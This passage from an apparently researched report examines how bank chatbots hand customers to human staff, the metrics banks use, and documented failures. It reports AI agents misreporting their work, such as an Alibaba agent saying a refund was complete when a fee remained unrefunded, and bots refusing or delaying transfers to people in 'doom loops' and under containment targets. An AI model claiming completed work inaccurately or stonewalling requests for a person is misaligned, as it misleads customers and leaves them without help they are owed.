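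An average of £60 can also hide the cases that matter most. If 50 of the original 5,000 missed customers each lost £10,000 to a scam that a person would have stopped, they would lose £500,000 in total, more than the cost of all the other errors combined. A bank should measure recall separately for fraud and for distress, even if its overall recall is high.

Precision depends on the share of conversations that need a person, so a figure from a test may not apply to live use. Suppose half of the test conversations needed a handoff, and the detector had 90% precision and recall. It must then have wrongly transferred 10% of the conversations that didn't need one. At that rate, it would needlessly transfer 95,000 of the 950,000 live customers who don't need a person, and only 32% of its handoffs would be necessary. Atreya and colleagues do not report the mix in their test, so readers cannot work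 out what precision NatWest should expect with real customers.

Banks also have trouble counting missed handoffs in live use, because the software didn't notice them. Staff can read a sample of the conversations that the bot kept, or the bank can count the customers who come back. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, counted returning customers at T-Tech, where an LLM took over questions about a referral programme. In an eight-day randomised test, the share of conversations that closed without a human agent was 63.3% with the old bot and 80.8% with the new one.

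The share of customers who made contact again within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, which suggests that the new bot achieved that increase by solving more problems rather than by simply refusing to let people through. Some of the 28.9% who still came back may have had a new question.

### What a complete transfer includes

Bank of America's chatbot, Erica, has the best-documented transfer. When a customer needs a person, Erica directs them to the right employee by live chat or telephone, according to American Banker. The customer stays logged in, so they don't have to verify their identity again. The employee also receives the transcript and can start with the customer's problem, such as a transaction they were trying to cancel. This is how executives describe the design, and American Banker gives no figures for how often it works.

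Giving the customer a telephone number achieves much less. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, draws the line clearly. A reply counts as connecting the customer with a person if it does one of the following:

- transfers her to a human agent
- opens a ticket that a human specialist will handle
- tells her that a human agent will contact her
- links directly to a live chat with a human agent

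A telephone number, an email address or a link to a general help page doesn't count as a handoff. By this definition, the route in NatWest's triage system that directs some customers to a telephone line would not be a handoff. A direct line to a specialist team is much better than the bank's main number, but the customer still has to make the call. The precision and recall figures, both above 90%, measure whether the software recognised that a customer needed a person, not whether the customer reached one.

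**Identity.** A customer whose login doesn't carry over to the human agent may have to answer security questions. In the simulated bank that Shi and colleagues built, she must correctly give any two of her date of birth, email, telephone number and address. A fraudster could find all of these, so a recent fingerprint login may well be better evidence of identity. But if a thief has got into the app, a transfer that preserves the login also identifies him to the human agent as the customer. Staff should therefore check the customer's identity again before a risky action, such as changing the telephone number on the account.

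It is safer to route a customer by the most urgent problem in the whole conversation than by the latest message. If a customer reports a suspicious card payment and then asks about savings, a bot that routes by the latest message will send them to an adviser, and the fraud team won't hear about the payment.

A human agent who handles several chats at once may not have time to read a long transcript. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends giving the agent a short summary of the conversation, the customer's details and every action the AI has tried or taken. Knowing these actions keeps the agent from issuing a second refund or replacement card.

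A summary can also repeat the bot's mistakes. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, describes a customer who paid 653 but was refunded only 598. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The human agent who took over found a service fee that nobody had refunded. If she had read a summary saying "refund checked, no issue", she might have closed the case. Summaries should distinguish what the records show from what the bot concluded.

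### Queues and closing times

Call centres distinguish between warm and cold transfers. In a warm transfer, the first employee explains the problem to the second before leaving. In a cold transfer, the first employee passes the customer on without an explanation. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, surveyed customers and found that they preferred warm transfers even when these meant a longer wait. Chatbots usually make cold transfers. Erica's forwarded transcript falls between the two, because it contains the explanation but the employee still has to read it.

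Customers also seem to dislike transfers even when they don't have to repeat anything. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) asked participants to choose between queuing for a person who always solved the problem and starting at once with a bot, knowing that if the bot failed they would then have to queue for a person. Each participant made 33 choices and then had to sit through three of them in real time, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

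Participants chose the bot less often than would have minimised their average wait. This also happened when the researchers removed the labels, so that neither route mentioned a bot, and when both stages were certain to occur. In these versions, participants only had to wait and press a key, so they had nothing to explain twice. Forwarding the transcript to the agent would therefore remove only part of what people dislike about a transfer.

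Participants also chose the bot more often when the wait for a person after a failure was shorter, and Kagan and colleagues suggest giving these customers faster access to a person. A bank would still need to put urgent cases first, so that a customer whose bot couldn't explain a fee doesn't go ahead of someone who phoned because a thief was emptying her account.

Better detection of customers who need a human agent does little for them if it only moves them into a longer queue. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) argues that a firm has to decide jointly how much to rely on automation and how to allocate its limited staff.

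Outside staffed hours, customers may have no queue to join for a human agent. Nonninger (2026) observed in *Humans in the Loop* that banks' apps are available around the clock, but banks do not yet match this with the service customers expect. Bank of Scotland staffs its business chat for 96 of the week's 168 hours, so the bot cannot transfer customers to a person in that chat for 43% of the week.

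The bank then has to separate urgent questions from those that can wait. Helen's savings question can become a ticket, with the conversation attached and a time when somebody will call. Her card payment needs an emergency line that is open all night, or at least a bot that can freeze the card, because waiting until the team is back at 7am would be dangerous.

### Early and late handoffs

Alibaba's experiment offers the most detailed evidence on timing, although it concerns shopping, not banking. In August 2024, the company randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups. Workers in one group handled every chat themselves, while those in the other supervised an AI agent that took some of the standard problems.

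A chat could pass to the supervisor in three ways. One monitor checked whether the customer's request had moved beyond what the AI agent could do. Another looked for wording that showed frustration or doubt. The supervisor could also step in before either monitor reacted.

Wang and colleagues then matched each of these chats with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled alone. The table shows the differences. Wang and colleagues read their logarithmic estimates of duration as percentages, which is inaccurate for large changes, so the estimates here are converted to actual percentage changes.

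| How the chat continued | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor found the request too hard | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Monitor detected frustration | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

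Human workers could rescue a chat that was merely too hard for the AI agent, but they did much worse once the monitor had detected frustration, which tended to happen late in the conversation. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw these frustrated customers as lost causes and made less effort. After taking over, the workers sent them an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 in the chats that were too hard. They were also less likely to take the initiative, though they showed about as much empathy.

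This suggests, but doesn't prove, that earlier handoffs would have helped. Alibaba randomised the workers but not the timing of the handoffs. The researchers matched chats on how they began, including the topic and the tone of the first message, but the frustrated group contains only customers who later became frustrated, and some of them probably had problems that would have gone badly with a person too. The difference in effort is also fairly small. A firm could test the explanation directly by making its frustration monitor more sensitive for a random half of customers.

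A late handoff could be worse at a bank than at Alibaba, where a supervisor was already assigned to the chat and could read it. An angry bank customer may have to wait in a queue for an agent.

### How many times should she have to ask?

Shi and colleagues gave the AI agent in their simulated bank a strict rule for customers who want a person. If the AI agent can't solve the problem, it should offer a transfer and make one only if the customer agrees. If it can solve the problem, it should say so and try to help first, but it may transfer the customer after four requests. The bank's documents can override the rule in particular situations.

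This rule comes from a benchmark, which needs the AI agent to attempt the tasks, so it is not evidence that any real bank waits for a fourth request. But banks still have to decide how hard a bot should try before it passes the customer to a person.

There is a good case for letting the bot try once before it passes the customer to a person. Suppose the bot's attempt takes two minutes, and reaching a person and solving the problem takes 12. Trying the bot first saves time on average if its chance of success is greater than 2/12, or about 17%. With a 40% chance, it saves the customer an average of 2.8 minutes. It also shortens the queue for people who have no alternative. Customers may refuse this offer even when it would help them, as Kagan and colleagues' participants often did.

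The case for keeping the customer with the bot weakens each time it refuses to transfer her. If the first attempt fails and the chance of success falls to 10%, the customer loses 0.8 minutes on average from a second attempt, not counting her irritation. The bank has little reason to notice, because a bot can keep trying at almost no cost and, unlike a human agent, without holding up the next caller.

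The rule also relies on the AI agent to judge whether it can handle the problem. The best model that Shi and colleagues tested failed about three-quarters of the tasks, and the top models in Artificial Analysis' December 2026 ranking still failed about half. The customer may be a better judge, since she may have tried the same steps yesterday or be too ashamed to type that she has sent money to a fraudster. Experience also gives her some reason to doubt the chatbot. In a survey of 400 people by Kagan and colleagues, chatbots had resolved between 34% and 42% of requests, and human agents between 79% and 87%.

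*Agentic Metacognition* argues that the system should start the handoff itself, so that a frustrated customer doesn't have to keep asking for a person. This is a design principle rather than an experimental result, but it fits the evidence from Alibaba. By the customer's fourth request, the bot may have turned a simple question into the kind of conversation that human agents struggle to put right.

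A bank can avoid much of the conflict by putting the customer in the queue when she first asks for a person and letting the bot keep trying to help while she waits. She can leave the queue if the bot solves her problem, and otherwise she keeps her place. The exceptions are fraud and distress, where even an optional question from the bot may distract her. A customer who writes "someone is in my account, let me talk to a person" gives the bank two reasons to transfer her immediately, the possible fraud and her request for a person.

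## Containment targets and staffing

Every transfer to a human agent lowers the bot's containment rate, even when the bot was right to transfer the customer. A bank that sets a containment target therefore gives the people who run the bot a reason to reduce transfers. If the bank also bases its staffing on that rate, it may have too few agents to answer the calls.

### What the containment rate counts

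The formula is simple:

containment rate = conversations that end without a human agent ÷ all bot conversations

Suppose a bot has 1,000 conversations and 600 of them end without a handover to a person. The bot solved the problem in 450 of these, and the customer gave up in the other 150. The containment rate is 60%, but the resolution rate, the share of conversations in which the bot solved the problem, is 45%.

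If a call costs £6 in staff time, the bank appears to save £900 on the 150 customers who gave up. If 100 of them then telephone, those calls cost £600, and the bank saves only the £300 it would have spent on calls from the other 50, who never got an answer. If the telephone system logs the 100 calls as new enquiries, the bot's containment rate stays at 60%.

A bank can also raise containment without resolving more customers' problems. Suppose it moves the "speak to a person" button to a second menu, and 100 of the 400 customers who would have reached staff give up instead. Containment rises from 60% to 70%, but resolution stays at 45%. Teaching the bot to replace cards might raise containment by the same amount, and a manager who saw only the containment rate couldn't tell the two changes apart.

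Companies that sell chatbots often compare the cost of a chat with the much higher cost of a call. These figures are marketing unless a primary source, such as a bank's own accounts, supports them, and even correct figures can mislead. Suppose a chat costs £0.50 and a call costs £6. If all 1,000 customers had telephoned, the bank would have paid £6,000. With the bot, it pays £500 for the chats, £2,400 for the 400 handoffs and £600 for the 100 later calls, or £3,500 in total. It saves £2,500, less than half of the £5,500 it would save if chats replaced all the calls. It saves less if some of those customers would never have telephoned, and it also has to pay to build the bot and keep its answers up to date.

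### What firms report

In 2023, Bank of America added CashPro Chat, a version of Erica, to its online platform for corporate clients. Its containment rate is about 43%, which Abbey Novack, an executive responsible for the service, defined for American Banker as the percentage of inquiries the bot can answer without a live person. Novack did not describe any check that clients got what they needed. If the bank counts every chat that stayed with the bot, the 43% includes clients who gave up. Each chat opens with a disclosure that the bot isn't a live person, which may prompt some clients to ask for one sooner.

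The bank says that 65% of its corporate clients use CashPro Chat and that the bot handles more than 40% of their interactions. "Handles" could mean that the bot completes these interactions by itself or only that it receives them. If it only receives them, and contains 43% of what it receives, it completes only about 17% of these clients' interactions by itself. A manager would need to know which meaning is correct before deciding how many people to employ.

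CashPro Chat's rate is close to the 42% that Fifth Third reported for Jeanie and below the 54% of Cora conversations that NatWest completes "entirely digitally". A company's finance team asking about a wire transfer probably needs a person more often than a customer asking how to make a payment, so Cora's higher rate doesn't show that it is the better bot.

Call volumes are better evidence, because they include users who give up on the bot and phone instead. Bank of America reports that calls to its internal help desk have dropped 55%, which it attributes to Erica for Employees. Calls to the centre that supports Merrill's representatives fell about 38% in six years, while use of Ask Merrill rose 39%. But the bank began adapting Erica for employees during the pandemic, when the help desk was getting an unusually large number of calls from people working from home. If the bank measures the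 55% from that period, some of the drop would have happened anyway. Both figures also describe the bank's own staff, who, unlike most customers, can learn a tool's limits through regular use.

### Better measures

A bank should first look at whether the chatbot resolved the customer's problem, although it often can't determine this automatically. For some tasks it can check its records, for example to see whether it sent a replacement card. For others it has to ask the customer, and people who abandoned the chat are unlikely to fill in a survey.

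Repeat contact within a week is easier to count, provided the bank tracks customers across chat, telephone and branch. In the example above, this measure would count the 100 customers who telephoned but not the 50 who never came back. Some returning customers will have a new question, so the bank should compare the chatbot's repeat-contact rate with the rate among customers who asked a person about the same subject.

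Complaints, including those about access to staff, are a poor guide to how often a bot fails, because most people who give up on it don't complain. They are more useful for finding serious failures.

Reading transcripts can reveal wrong answers that the customer didn't notice. If reviewers find 20 errors in a random sample of 400 conversations, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 7%. That is precise enough to identify a chatbot that performs badly, but not to show whether an update cut errors from 5% to 4%. Serious errors may be too rare to appear in the sample, so the bank should sample conversations about fraud separately.

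These measures make a change in containment much easier to interpret. In T-Tech's test, repeat contact fell as containment rose. If both had risen, the new bot would probably have been failing to hand over people it couldn't help.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's largest bank, put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. The bot identifies what callers want and passes them to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*.

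In late July, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) declared 45 customer service roles redundant because, it said, its bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. These roles were half of the 90 job cuts described in the Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*. The other cuts included staff who answered customers' online chats, work that the union said CBA was also doing in India.

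Even if calls fell by 2,000 a week, that was a weak reason to cut 45 jobs. The drop equals 44 calls a week for each employee, or one every 51 minutes of a 38-hour week. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, which is enough work for nine full-time employees, or perhaps 12 after allowing for breaks and training. The 45 employees may have had other duties, though, and the bank may have expected calls to keep falling.

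The Finance Sector Union's members disputed that calls were falling. In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the union wrote that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. It also accused the bank of refusing to be open about call volumes, and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

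Both sides could have been right. If calls would have risen by 5,000 a week without the bot but rose by 3,000 with it, the bot prevented 2,000 calls a week and staff still had 3,000 more to answer. A bank has to base staffing on the number of calls that arrive, even if the bot has prevented others.

CBA reversed the decision in August. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) quoted the bank's statement that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank conceded that the roles were not redundant and it should have been more thorough. It apologised to the 45 employees, let them choose whether to stay, move to another role or leave, and promised to review its internal processes.

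The bank did not mention call volumes in that statement or say that the bot had failed. According to the union, management admitted it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, also reported that CBA conceded that calls had risen.

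The union later made two further claims in *An industry at risk*, written by McPherson, its assistant national secretary. The union said that the bot had directed calls so badly that frustrated customers had to ring back repeatedly, and that CBA had agreed to pause the rollout. Figures for repeat calls could confirm or refute the first claim, but neither side has published any.

CBA has since kept investing in both automation and service staff. By the end of 2025, its chatbot, Ceba, could help with more than 200 tasks and connect customers to a representative, according to Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025). In June 2026 the bank committed A$140 million to customer service, promising in *CommBank invests $140 million to unify customer experience* (2026) that customers would be able to start a task online and finish it by phone or in a branch without repeating themselves.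 In July, iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reported plans to extend an AI agent that connects customers to the appropriate support.

Commonwealth Bank's *Future workforce* (2026) describes a training programme for employees that the bank launched in February 2026, costing about A$90 million over three years. McPherson says the bank now also discusses expected AI-related changes with some teams before formally announcing them, as the union had wanted in 2025.

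Larger job cuts followed, but they are weak evidence about the effects of chatbots. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reported that the union had counted more than 1,000 cuts for the year by September 2026, and that the bank said over 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles. Many of the lost jobs were in technology. When the bank cut about 300 jobs in February, South Western Times' *Commonwealth Bank Australia cuts 300 jobs* noted that nobody had specifically linked them to AI, unlike the earlier 45. A parliamentary committee has scheduled two days of hearings in November with the heads of the four largest banks, and job losses are likely to take up much of the questioning, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

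### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company known for "buy now, pay later" loans, made much larger claims for its assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology. In early 2024 it announced the first month's results, which FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reprinted:

- 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats
- work equivalent to that of 700 full-time human agents
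- customer satisfaction equal to that of human agents
- 25% fewer repeat inquiries
- under two minutes to resolve a request, compared with 11 before

The two-thirds figure is a share of chats, not a containment rate, because Klarna did not say how many of these customers went on to speak to a person. The fall in repeat inquiries is more informative, but without a starting figure it could mean a drop from 20% to 15% or from 4% to 3%.

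Klarna did not explain the figure of 700 either. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, a month's work for roughly 2,600 people handling one chat at a time. The company may have assumed that each person would handle about four at once, or the 11 minutes may include time the customer spent waiting.

In 2025 Klarna resumed hiring people for customer service, though its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said it would not fully reverse its AI strategy, ITPro reported. He envisaged AI providing basic support, with staff available to customers who chose a premium service. This would serve fraud victims on the basic service poorly unless urgent cases could also reach a person.

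In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Klarna claimed "no drop in consumer satisfaction" since the assistant's rollout, and in the third quarter it again said the assistant was level with human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't deal with more complicated questions. An average satisfaction score could hide these problems if most questions were easy.

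The assistant's workload grew in the same year that Klarna resumed hiring. In November, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time human agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to Global Payroll Association's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). That is about $70,000 per agent, which seems high for a year's pay in customer service, so the $60 million may cover a longer period or include other savings.

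Klarna still used both an AI assistant and human agents in early 2026. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* described an assistant doing the work of more than 850 people and a test of on-demand staffing, in which human agents, some recruited from Klarna's customers, log in when the company needs them. On-demand staffing makes it cheaper to cover busy periods, but agents who work only occasionally may have less experience of difficult cases than the employees Klarna laid off.

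### Does automation free staff for harder cases?

When CBA introduced its voice bot, it said automating simple queries would let staff concentrate on those that "need empathy and experience". Banks often make this argument, and it is sound as long as the bank keeps enough staff.

Suppose a bank receives 600 simple enquiries that take an employee four minutes each and 400 hard ones that take 12, for a total of 7,200 minutes. A bot then solves 450 of the simple ones. Staff have 45% fewer enquiries but only 25% less work, because the average remaining enquiry takes almost ten minutes instead of about seven. If the bank cuts staff time by 45%, it will have over a quarter less than it needs. If it cuts staff time by 25%, it can cope, but it would have to cut less than that to give the hard cases more attention than before.

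There is little evidence that this happens in practice. CBA says that Compass AI, an assistant for its business bankers, has answered more than 500,000 of their questions and made knowledge base searches over three times faster, giving staff more time for customers. It did not publish how much more time, or whether customers got better results. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank has also credited its AI messaging app with cutting call centre waiting times by 40%. Shorter waits should help customers with hard problems too, but the figure doesn't cover what happened once somebody answered. If the union's account of 2025 is right, the voice bot had the opposite effect, at least for a time, with team leaders taking calls instead of supervising.

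In *AI-Powered Virtual Assistants Struggle with Complex Tasks* (2026), the research company JD Power reported on surveys of 18,028 US bank and credit card customers between January and March. Satisfaction with virtual assistants dropped sharply when customers tried to solve a problem, dispute a charge or identify fraud, although JD Power did not publish the size of the drop. Jennifer White, who leads its financial services research, said limited access to staff was trapping customers in self-service loops.

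Only 28% of national bank and credit card app customers used a virtual assistant, which limits how many calls the assistants can replace. Those who did rated their apps 736 out of 1,000 overall, 18 points higher than those who didn't. But they were also younger, more comfortable with technology and heavier users of the apps, so the assistants may not explain the higher ratings. In 2025, JD Power found that both use and satisfaction had declined. It then redesigned its surveys, so these 2026 scores can't show whether assistants have improved since.

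Staff also need preparation if their remaining work will be harder. In the Finance Sector Union's surveys, half of workers had received no AI training, and three-quarters felt unprepared to work alongside AI or weren't sure. People who answer a union's survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Even so, cutting experienced staff would worsen any skills shortage. Kathryn Sullivan, one of the 45 CBA workers whose roles were declared redundant, had worked at the bank for 25 years and had helped test a chatbot's replies. ITPro reported that she chose not to return when the bank offered the jobs back.

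## What goes wrong for customers

The CFPB's June 2023 report is the founding document on the harm that bank chatbots can do. The CFPB found that the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots. It also cited an estimate by the market research firm Insider Intelligence that 98 million people, or 37% of the population, had used one in 2022. The 37% probably refers to adults, since 98 million is only 29% of the country's roughly 333 million residents.

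The CFPB illustrated the harms with eight complaints from the public. A complaint can show how a failure unfolded, from the customer's question to what she lost, but not how often such failures happen. Even a count of complaints would understate them, because most people who give up on a bot don't complain, and a customer who believes a wrong answer doesn't know she has reason to. The complaints also give only the customer's side. Seven of the eight date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they probably describe the older bot designs.

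The CFPB has since archived its blog post on the report, with a notice that the information may be outdated. Some of the best newer evidence comes from Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Its ombudsmen consider both sides and publish their reasons. Their decisions don't show how often problems occur either, since only customers who remain unhappy after the firm's own reply take their complaints to the ombudsman.

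### Wrong and incomplete answers

Suppose Helen asks when her credit card payment is due, and the bot tells her the 28th when the right date is the 25th. She pays on the 27th and the bank charges a late fee. She may never connect the fee with the chat. If she does, she has to show what the bot told her.

There is little direct evidence of banks' chatbots giving wrong answers. To show that chatbots make such mistakes, the CFPB cited studies of ChatGPT and similar general-purpose tools, not tests of banks' bots. The British consumer organisation Which? also tested general-purpose tools. ChatGPT sent people looking for a lost pension to an advice service that no longer exists, and Microsoft's Copilot quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. A bank's bot that answers only from current, approved documents should avoid such mistakes.

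In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5588875* (2025), a NatWest customer complained that Cora, the bank's chatbot, and several call handlers had given him incorrect and conflicting information. NatWest accepted that it had sometimes misinformed him, for example about when its complaints team was available. It had paid him £200, which the ombudsman considered fair. The decision doesn't separate Cora's mistakes from those of the staff, and none of the mistakes it describes led to a fee.

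In the CFPB's clearest example involving a fee, a customer whose card payment was due that day tried the chat, but the virtual assistant sent her in circles without giving her an answer. She expected a late fee and a mark on her credit record, although she wrote before the bank had imposed either. The CFPB also suggested that automated systems may be less likely than staff to waive fees, but its source was an article about rent-setting software.

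Missing records may explain part of the gap in the evidence. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5841033* (2026), Santander had no transcript of a customer's chat, and said it would have kept one only if he had logged in first. The ombudsman accepted the customer's version of events but rejected his complaint. He had wanted his full card number, which a bot was unlikely to reveal and which he could have found by logging in. If the same bot told a customer the wrong fee when they weren't logged in, they would have no proof without a screenshot.

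Customers may also be less likely to double-check an answer from their bank's chatbot. In a survey of 2,504 US adults for TD Bank, reported in EMARKETER's *Banks still beat AI on consumer trust* (2026), 85% trusted their bank as a source of information and 62% trusted AI. The survey didn't test how people respond to a bank's own chatbot, but if customers extend some of their trust in the bank to its chatbot, a mistake by that chatbot could do more damage than the same mistake by ChatGPT.

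### Disputes that nobody opens

A customer who writes "I never got the sofa" is disputing a payment, but a bot that reacts only to certain words may treat her message as a question about delivery. If it does, nobody opens a case, and she may lose time she needs to meet a deadline.

A bot can also recognise the subject and still be useless, because it looks up the record that the customer says is wrong. One person told the CFPB that a mortgage company couldn't obtain their credit report, which seemed to be frozen. The credit reporting firm's automated system confirmed that the report was unfrozen, which the customer already knew from the website. They wanted to know why the mortgage company still couldn't get it. After two weeks of calls, they had not reached anyone who could explain, and their refinancing was on hold.

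The CFPB's main example of a lost dispute is harder to attribute to software, because the chat agents involved could have been bots or people. An agent on a bank's chat service promised a customer that the bank would open a dispute and give him a temporary credit within 48 hours. The following week, he had neither. A second "chat agent" confirmed that the first had never opened the case and made the same promise, which the bank also failed to keep.

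The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5940602* (2026) has the same ambiguity. A Halifax customer wanted to dispute a £196 debit card payment for a holiday let. The chat closed without an answer, and the next day the chat gave him information about a credit card dispute. He then raised the dispute by phone and eventually won it. Halifax offered him £130 for the poor service, including its slow handling of his complaint.

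The software's role is clear in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4835349* (2024), although the customer, Mr H, was making a complaint, not disputing a payment. In September 2023 he asked NatWest's bot how to add a QR code to his wallet. When it failed to understand him after several attempts, he said he wanted to complain. The bot recognised this and asked for details, but he declined to give them and demanded a senior manager. The bot then kept repeating itself and didn't log the complaint. He had to start again three days later, and NatWest logged the complaint the next day, after a human agent referred it. The ombudsman said the first chat should have been enough for NatWest to log it.

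The four-day delay did Mr H little financial harm. It could matter much more to somebody who reports an unauthorised payment near a deadline.

### Doom loops

Mr H was also in what the CFPB calls a doom loop. He asked for a human, but the bot didn't recognise the request because, as NatWest later explained, it responded only to specific wording. When he came back and asked again, it gave him a list of options. He chose "account opening query", although he wasn't opening an account, and a human agent joined within minutes.

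So the bank did have staff available, and its bot would connect customers to them more readily for a possible sale than for a complaint. The ombudsman found this unreasonable. She faulted the bot only for offering no other way to get an answer to the question about the QR code, not for failing to answer it. After further problems with telephone lines and unanswered messages, NatWest had to pay £300 in total.

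Loops can have different causes. One person who complained to the CFPB had received a debt collection notice from a firm where he had no account, and the firm's chatbot kept telling him to log in. Another customer's chatbot repeatedly asked which account she was calling about. A third froze on its typing screen, a problem that a better language model would not fix. The first firm had not planned for people without accounts, while the other two probably had faulty software.

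A filter can also shut out a customer by mistake. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025, Virgin Money's bot scolded a customer because it treated the bank's own name as an insult. This error is embarrassing but easy to find by testing the filter with the bank's name.

Delays can harm even customers who eventually get through. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5297356* (2025), Ulster Bank's chatbot timed out and made a couple repeat information while they were opening a joint account. The bank said its bot was still at an early stage of development and offered £300 for the whole episode. Some of the delay had other causes, such as unclear images of the couple's identity documents.

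The payments company DECTA surveyed 1,506 consumers about blocked payments and analysed 159,600 reviews of ten banking and payment apps, according to FF News' *AI Chatbots in Banking Apps Resolve Blocked Payments Just 11% of the Time*. A chatbot solved the problem in 11.4% of cases, 50% of users had to go on to a human agent, and 14.9% got no resolution from the bot.

The three figures are probably shares of everyone with a blocked payment, although The Paypers presented the last two as shares of the people who went through a chatbot. They add up to 76.3%, exactly the share of people who dealt with a chatbot at any point. If they are shares of everyone, the bots solved about 15% of the problems they received, passed on about two-thirds, and left about a fifth unresolved. The unresolved fifth is more worrying than the high share of handoffs, which isn't necessarily a fault. A bank may have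 blocked the payment because it suspected fraud, and it would be unwise to let a bot release the money.

Many bots also lack the functions they need to solve problems. Turner reports in *New Benchmark Finds Banking Chatbots Falling Short* that the research company BehindLogin observed customers using bots inside the apps of 20 providers. Only seven bots reliably understood everyday language, and only six could complete tasks on an account. The others mostly sent customers back to the app or the support pages. Watching real customers is a good method, but Turner doesn't say how many BehindLogin watched, so the counts are a rough guide.

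The CFPB argued that competition does little to remove doom loops because customers usually discover them after they have joined. Some customers never chose the firm, since borrowers can't normally pick the company that collects their mortgage payments and debtors don't pick their debt collectors.

### Vulnerability, bereavement and fraud in progress

NatWest could tell that Mr H might need extra help because his disability was already on his account record. The bank had a telephone line for vulnerable customers and had told him about it in 2022, but neither the bot nor the staff who handled his complaint directed him to it. The ombudsman thought the line should have been easy to find when he needed it. The bank could easily have used his account record to show him the number, without the difficult task of detecting distress from his wording.

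Poor service can also harm customers' health. The customer who received conflicting information from Cora and the call handlers had diabetes, and said the stress raised his blood sugar. NatWest gave him a single point of contact so that he could avoid the bot and the main telephone lines, but he said this didn't help him.

In bereavement cases, the likely failure is that the chatbot gives correct instructions for the wrong situation. A widow asks how to close an account, meaning her late husband's, and the bot gives her the steps for customers closing their own, which begin with a login that only he had. Merrill's procedure runs to six pages, which suggests that even a bot that detects the death can't help much with a standard reply.

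Fraud in progress is harder for a chatbot to notice and more expensive to miss. A customer following a fraudster's instructions may ask only how to raise her transfer limit, and a correct answer helps the fraudster take her money. A human agent might ask why she needs the higher limit, although a hurried one might not.

None of the CFPB's eight complaints or these ombudsman decisions describes a bot that missed a bereavement or a fraud in progress. This is weak reassurance, because someone who has lost £10,000 will probably complain about the payment and may not mention asking a chatbot about transfer limits an hour earlier. A bank could look for such cases by checking whether confirmed fraud victims had used the bot shortly before they paid.

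### Limited English and disability

A bot that depends on particular phrases is hardest to use for people who don't know those phrases. The CFPB warned that bots trained on a narrow range of language may fail people with limited English, but it gave no figures. Evidence from elsewhere supports the warning. NatWest's triage system screens out messages in languages other than English, and one model in OffTopicEval became far more likely to refuse legitimate questions in Hindi after a change to its instructions.

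The only test of this on banks' own bots comes from Kindlee, a company that audits chatbots for financial firms. The Canary's *Bank AI chatbots are failing disabled, immigrant and older users* (2026) reported that Kindlee held 98 conversations with the bots of nine firms, including Aviva, HSBC, PayPal and Santander. The testers used six customer profiles, five of which represented vulnerable customers. Kindlee judged 82.7% of interactions with vulnerable users to be severe or critical failures.

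Its individual examples are more persuasive than that figure. One bot told an older customer to log in to online banking after she had said she had no digital access. Other bots required visually impaired users to pass a check that depended on sight. These are plain design faults, and a bank can look for them without a scoring system.

The overall rate depends on Kindlee's proprietary index, and Kindlee has a commercial interest in a high rate. It told firms that spending €5 million on compliance would return 1,578% over three years. The Canary also gave no result for the sixth profile, so it doesn't show whether the bots failed ordinary customers just as often. If they did, the failures would be evidence of poor service but not of discrimination. The 98 conversations average fewer than two for each combination of the nine firms and six profiles, which is too few to rank the firms.

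### Exposure of personal data

People tell chatbots things that a form would never ask for. A customer desperate for help may type her card number, her diagnosis or the details of her divorce, all of which is saved in the transcript. An intruder who gets into the stored transcripts can then see information that the bank may not have meant to collect.

The CFPB's main example of a breach is the 2018 attack on Ticketmaster's British business, which had a chatbot from the supplier Inbenta on its payments page. Attackers altered Inbenta's code to record what customers entered, without needing to trick the bot into saying anything. The attack affected 9.4 million people and exposed the details of 60,000 payment cards. Banks that buy their bots from outside firms face the same kind of risk, though the example doesn't show how well they manage it.

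Discarding transcripts, as Ryt Bank does, avoids this risk but can leave customers without evidence, as happened at Santander. A reasonable compromise is to keep the conversation for as long as the customer could complain about it, remove card numbers and passwords automatically, and limit which employees can read the rest.

### Impostor bots

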